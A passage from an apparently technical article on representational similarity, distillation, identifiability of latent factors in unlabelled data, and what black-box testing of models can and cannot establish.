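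Nielsen and colleagues also trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with up to 20 runs for each of five widths between 16 and 256 units. Wider networks had output distributions that were closer together and representations that were more similar, and the results varied less between runs. This agrees with the trend Roeder and colleagues reported, although the networks had only two-dimensional representations and the analysis left out runs with an accuracy of 90% or less.

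Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' mean-centred logits, it is

$$d_{\text{logit}}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2}.$$

They prove that the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu_m$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the $m$ directions in which they vary most. For example, if $m=50$, $\mu_m=0.1$ and the squared distance is 1, the correlation is at least 0.8. A model that barely uses one of its dimensions has a small $\mu_m$, and the guarantee becomes weak.

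A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if no probability in either model is below some positive number $\tau$. But the squared distance can then be as large as

$$\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}$$

times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1 in 50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting guarantee is of little practical use, and show that a better proof could not improve its dependence on $\tau$ by much.

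### Studying a copy of the model

These results matter to an analyst who trains a copy of a black box and then looks inside the copy. The 2026 study tests this case with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher learned to recognise 33 kinds of birds and 33 attributes, such as crest colour, in generated pictures. The students were trained only on the teacher's predictions about the kind of bird. The study then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from each student's representation.

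| Model | Accuracy on kinds of birds | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained with the KL divergence closely matched the teacher's answers about birds. But its representation lost almost all information about the attributes, scoring little better than the 0.03 expected from guessing. The other students kept most of this information but still scored 17 to 20 points below the teacher, even with a correlation of 0.99.

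Part of the gap may come from how well each training method worked, not from the distance itself. The students trained on logits ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise it. On CIFAR-100, a set of ordinary photographs in 100 classes, the pattern was similar but weaker, with a correlation of 0.52 for the KL student and about 0.77 for the other two. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the distillation of large language models.

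The useful information is in the teacher's probabilities for unlikely labels, which commercial APIs often don't give to outsiders. But if those probabilities are mostly noise, a student trained to match every logit will learn the noise too.

### Independent factors in unlabelled data

A next-token predictor returns thousands of probabilities for every text, and each gives an equation that the model's representation of the text must satisfy. A model that learns to generate unlabelled pictures is less constrained, because training compares only the overall distribution of its pictures with that of the data. In 2019, Locatello and others proved that unlabelled data cannot reveal the independent factors behind them without further assumptions.

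Suppose that two independent factors, size and brightness, determine each picture, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call them $z_1$ and $z_2$. The mixtures

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and follow the same normal distribution. A model that uses the mixtures as its factors, and undoes the mixing before drawing, generates exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. Even an infinite collection of pictures would fit both models equally well.

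Mixing also works for factors that are not normally distributed. If the factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each one to a normally distributed value, mix these values as above, and convert the results back. For example, a size of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.5 become 0.82 and 0.82. The new factors are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both size and brightness. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for independent factors with any smooth distribution.

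One assumption that makes the factors recoverable is that they combine linearly and at most one of them is normal. Two independent uniform factors fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where a high value of one coordinate limits the values of the other, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. The stretching and squeezing would preserve independence, but it isn't linear. Independent component analysis uses the dependence that rotation introduces to recover the factors, except for their order, sign and scale.

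Additional information about the data can also help. Suppose the pictures come from two known sources, and the standard deviation of size is twice as large in the second source as in the first, while that of brightness is the same in both. Size and brightness are independent within each source, but the two mixtures have a covariance of $(4-1)/2=1.5$ in the second source, so only the original factors are independent in both. Pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor also help, because changing size alone changes both mixtures. Other approaches restrict how the factors produce the picture, for instance by letting each factor affect only a few pixels.

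The assumption that the real factors are independent may be wrong. Size and brightness, for example, would be correlated if larger objects were usually closer to the light. Nielsen and colleagues cite work by Träuble and others showing that methods based on independence are not robust when the real factors are correlated.

The theorem limits what a model can learn from unlabelled pictures during training, but it doesn't limit what an analyst can measure afterwards. An analyst who can generate pictures that differ only in size can run them through the trained encoder and see which coordinates change. This works even if the encoder hasn't found the true factors, but the analyst needs to know which factors to vary.

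### Questions that these limits leave open to testing

These results do not cast doubt on outputs that an analyst has observed. The email classifier that accepted "25.net" made an error, regardless of its hidden states or the results of further tests. Similarly, the logos that Kauffmann and colleagues added to photographs of trucks made a classifier built on CLIP less accurate, and an equivalent model with different internals would have made the same errors.

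The same applies to comparisons between inputs. If one sensor reading changes, everything else stays the same, and the anomaly score falls, then the change in that reading caused the fall. An analyst can report this, and predict that repeating the test on the same version of the detector will give the same result, without knowing how the detector works internally.

Random sampling extends such findings to untested inputs from the same source. A long run of randomly sampled customer requests without an error puts a probable upper limit on the failure rate, as random strings do when used to check an automaton. This is consistent with Moore's theorem because rare failures are still possible, and a customer could deliberately search for them.

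For a model that samples its replies, a single harmful reply proves that the model can produce one, but not how often it does.
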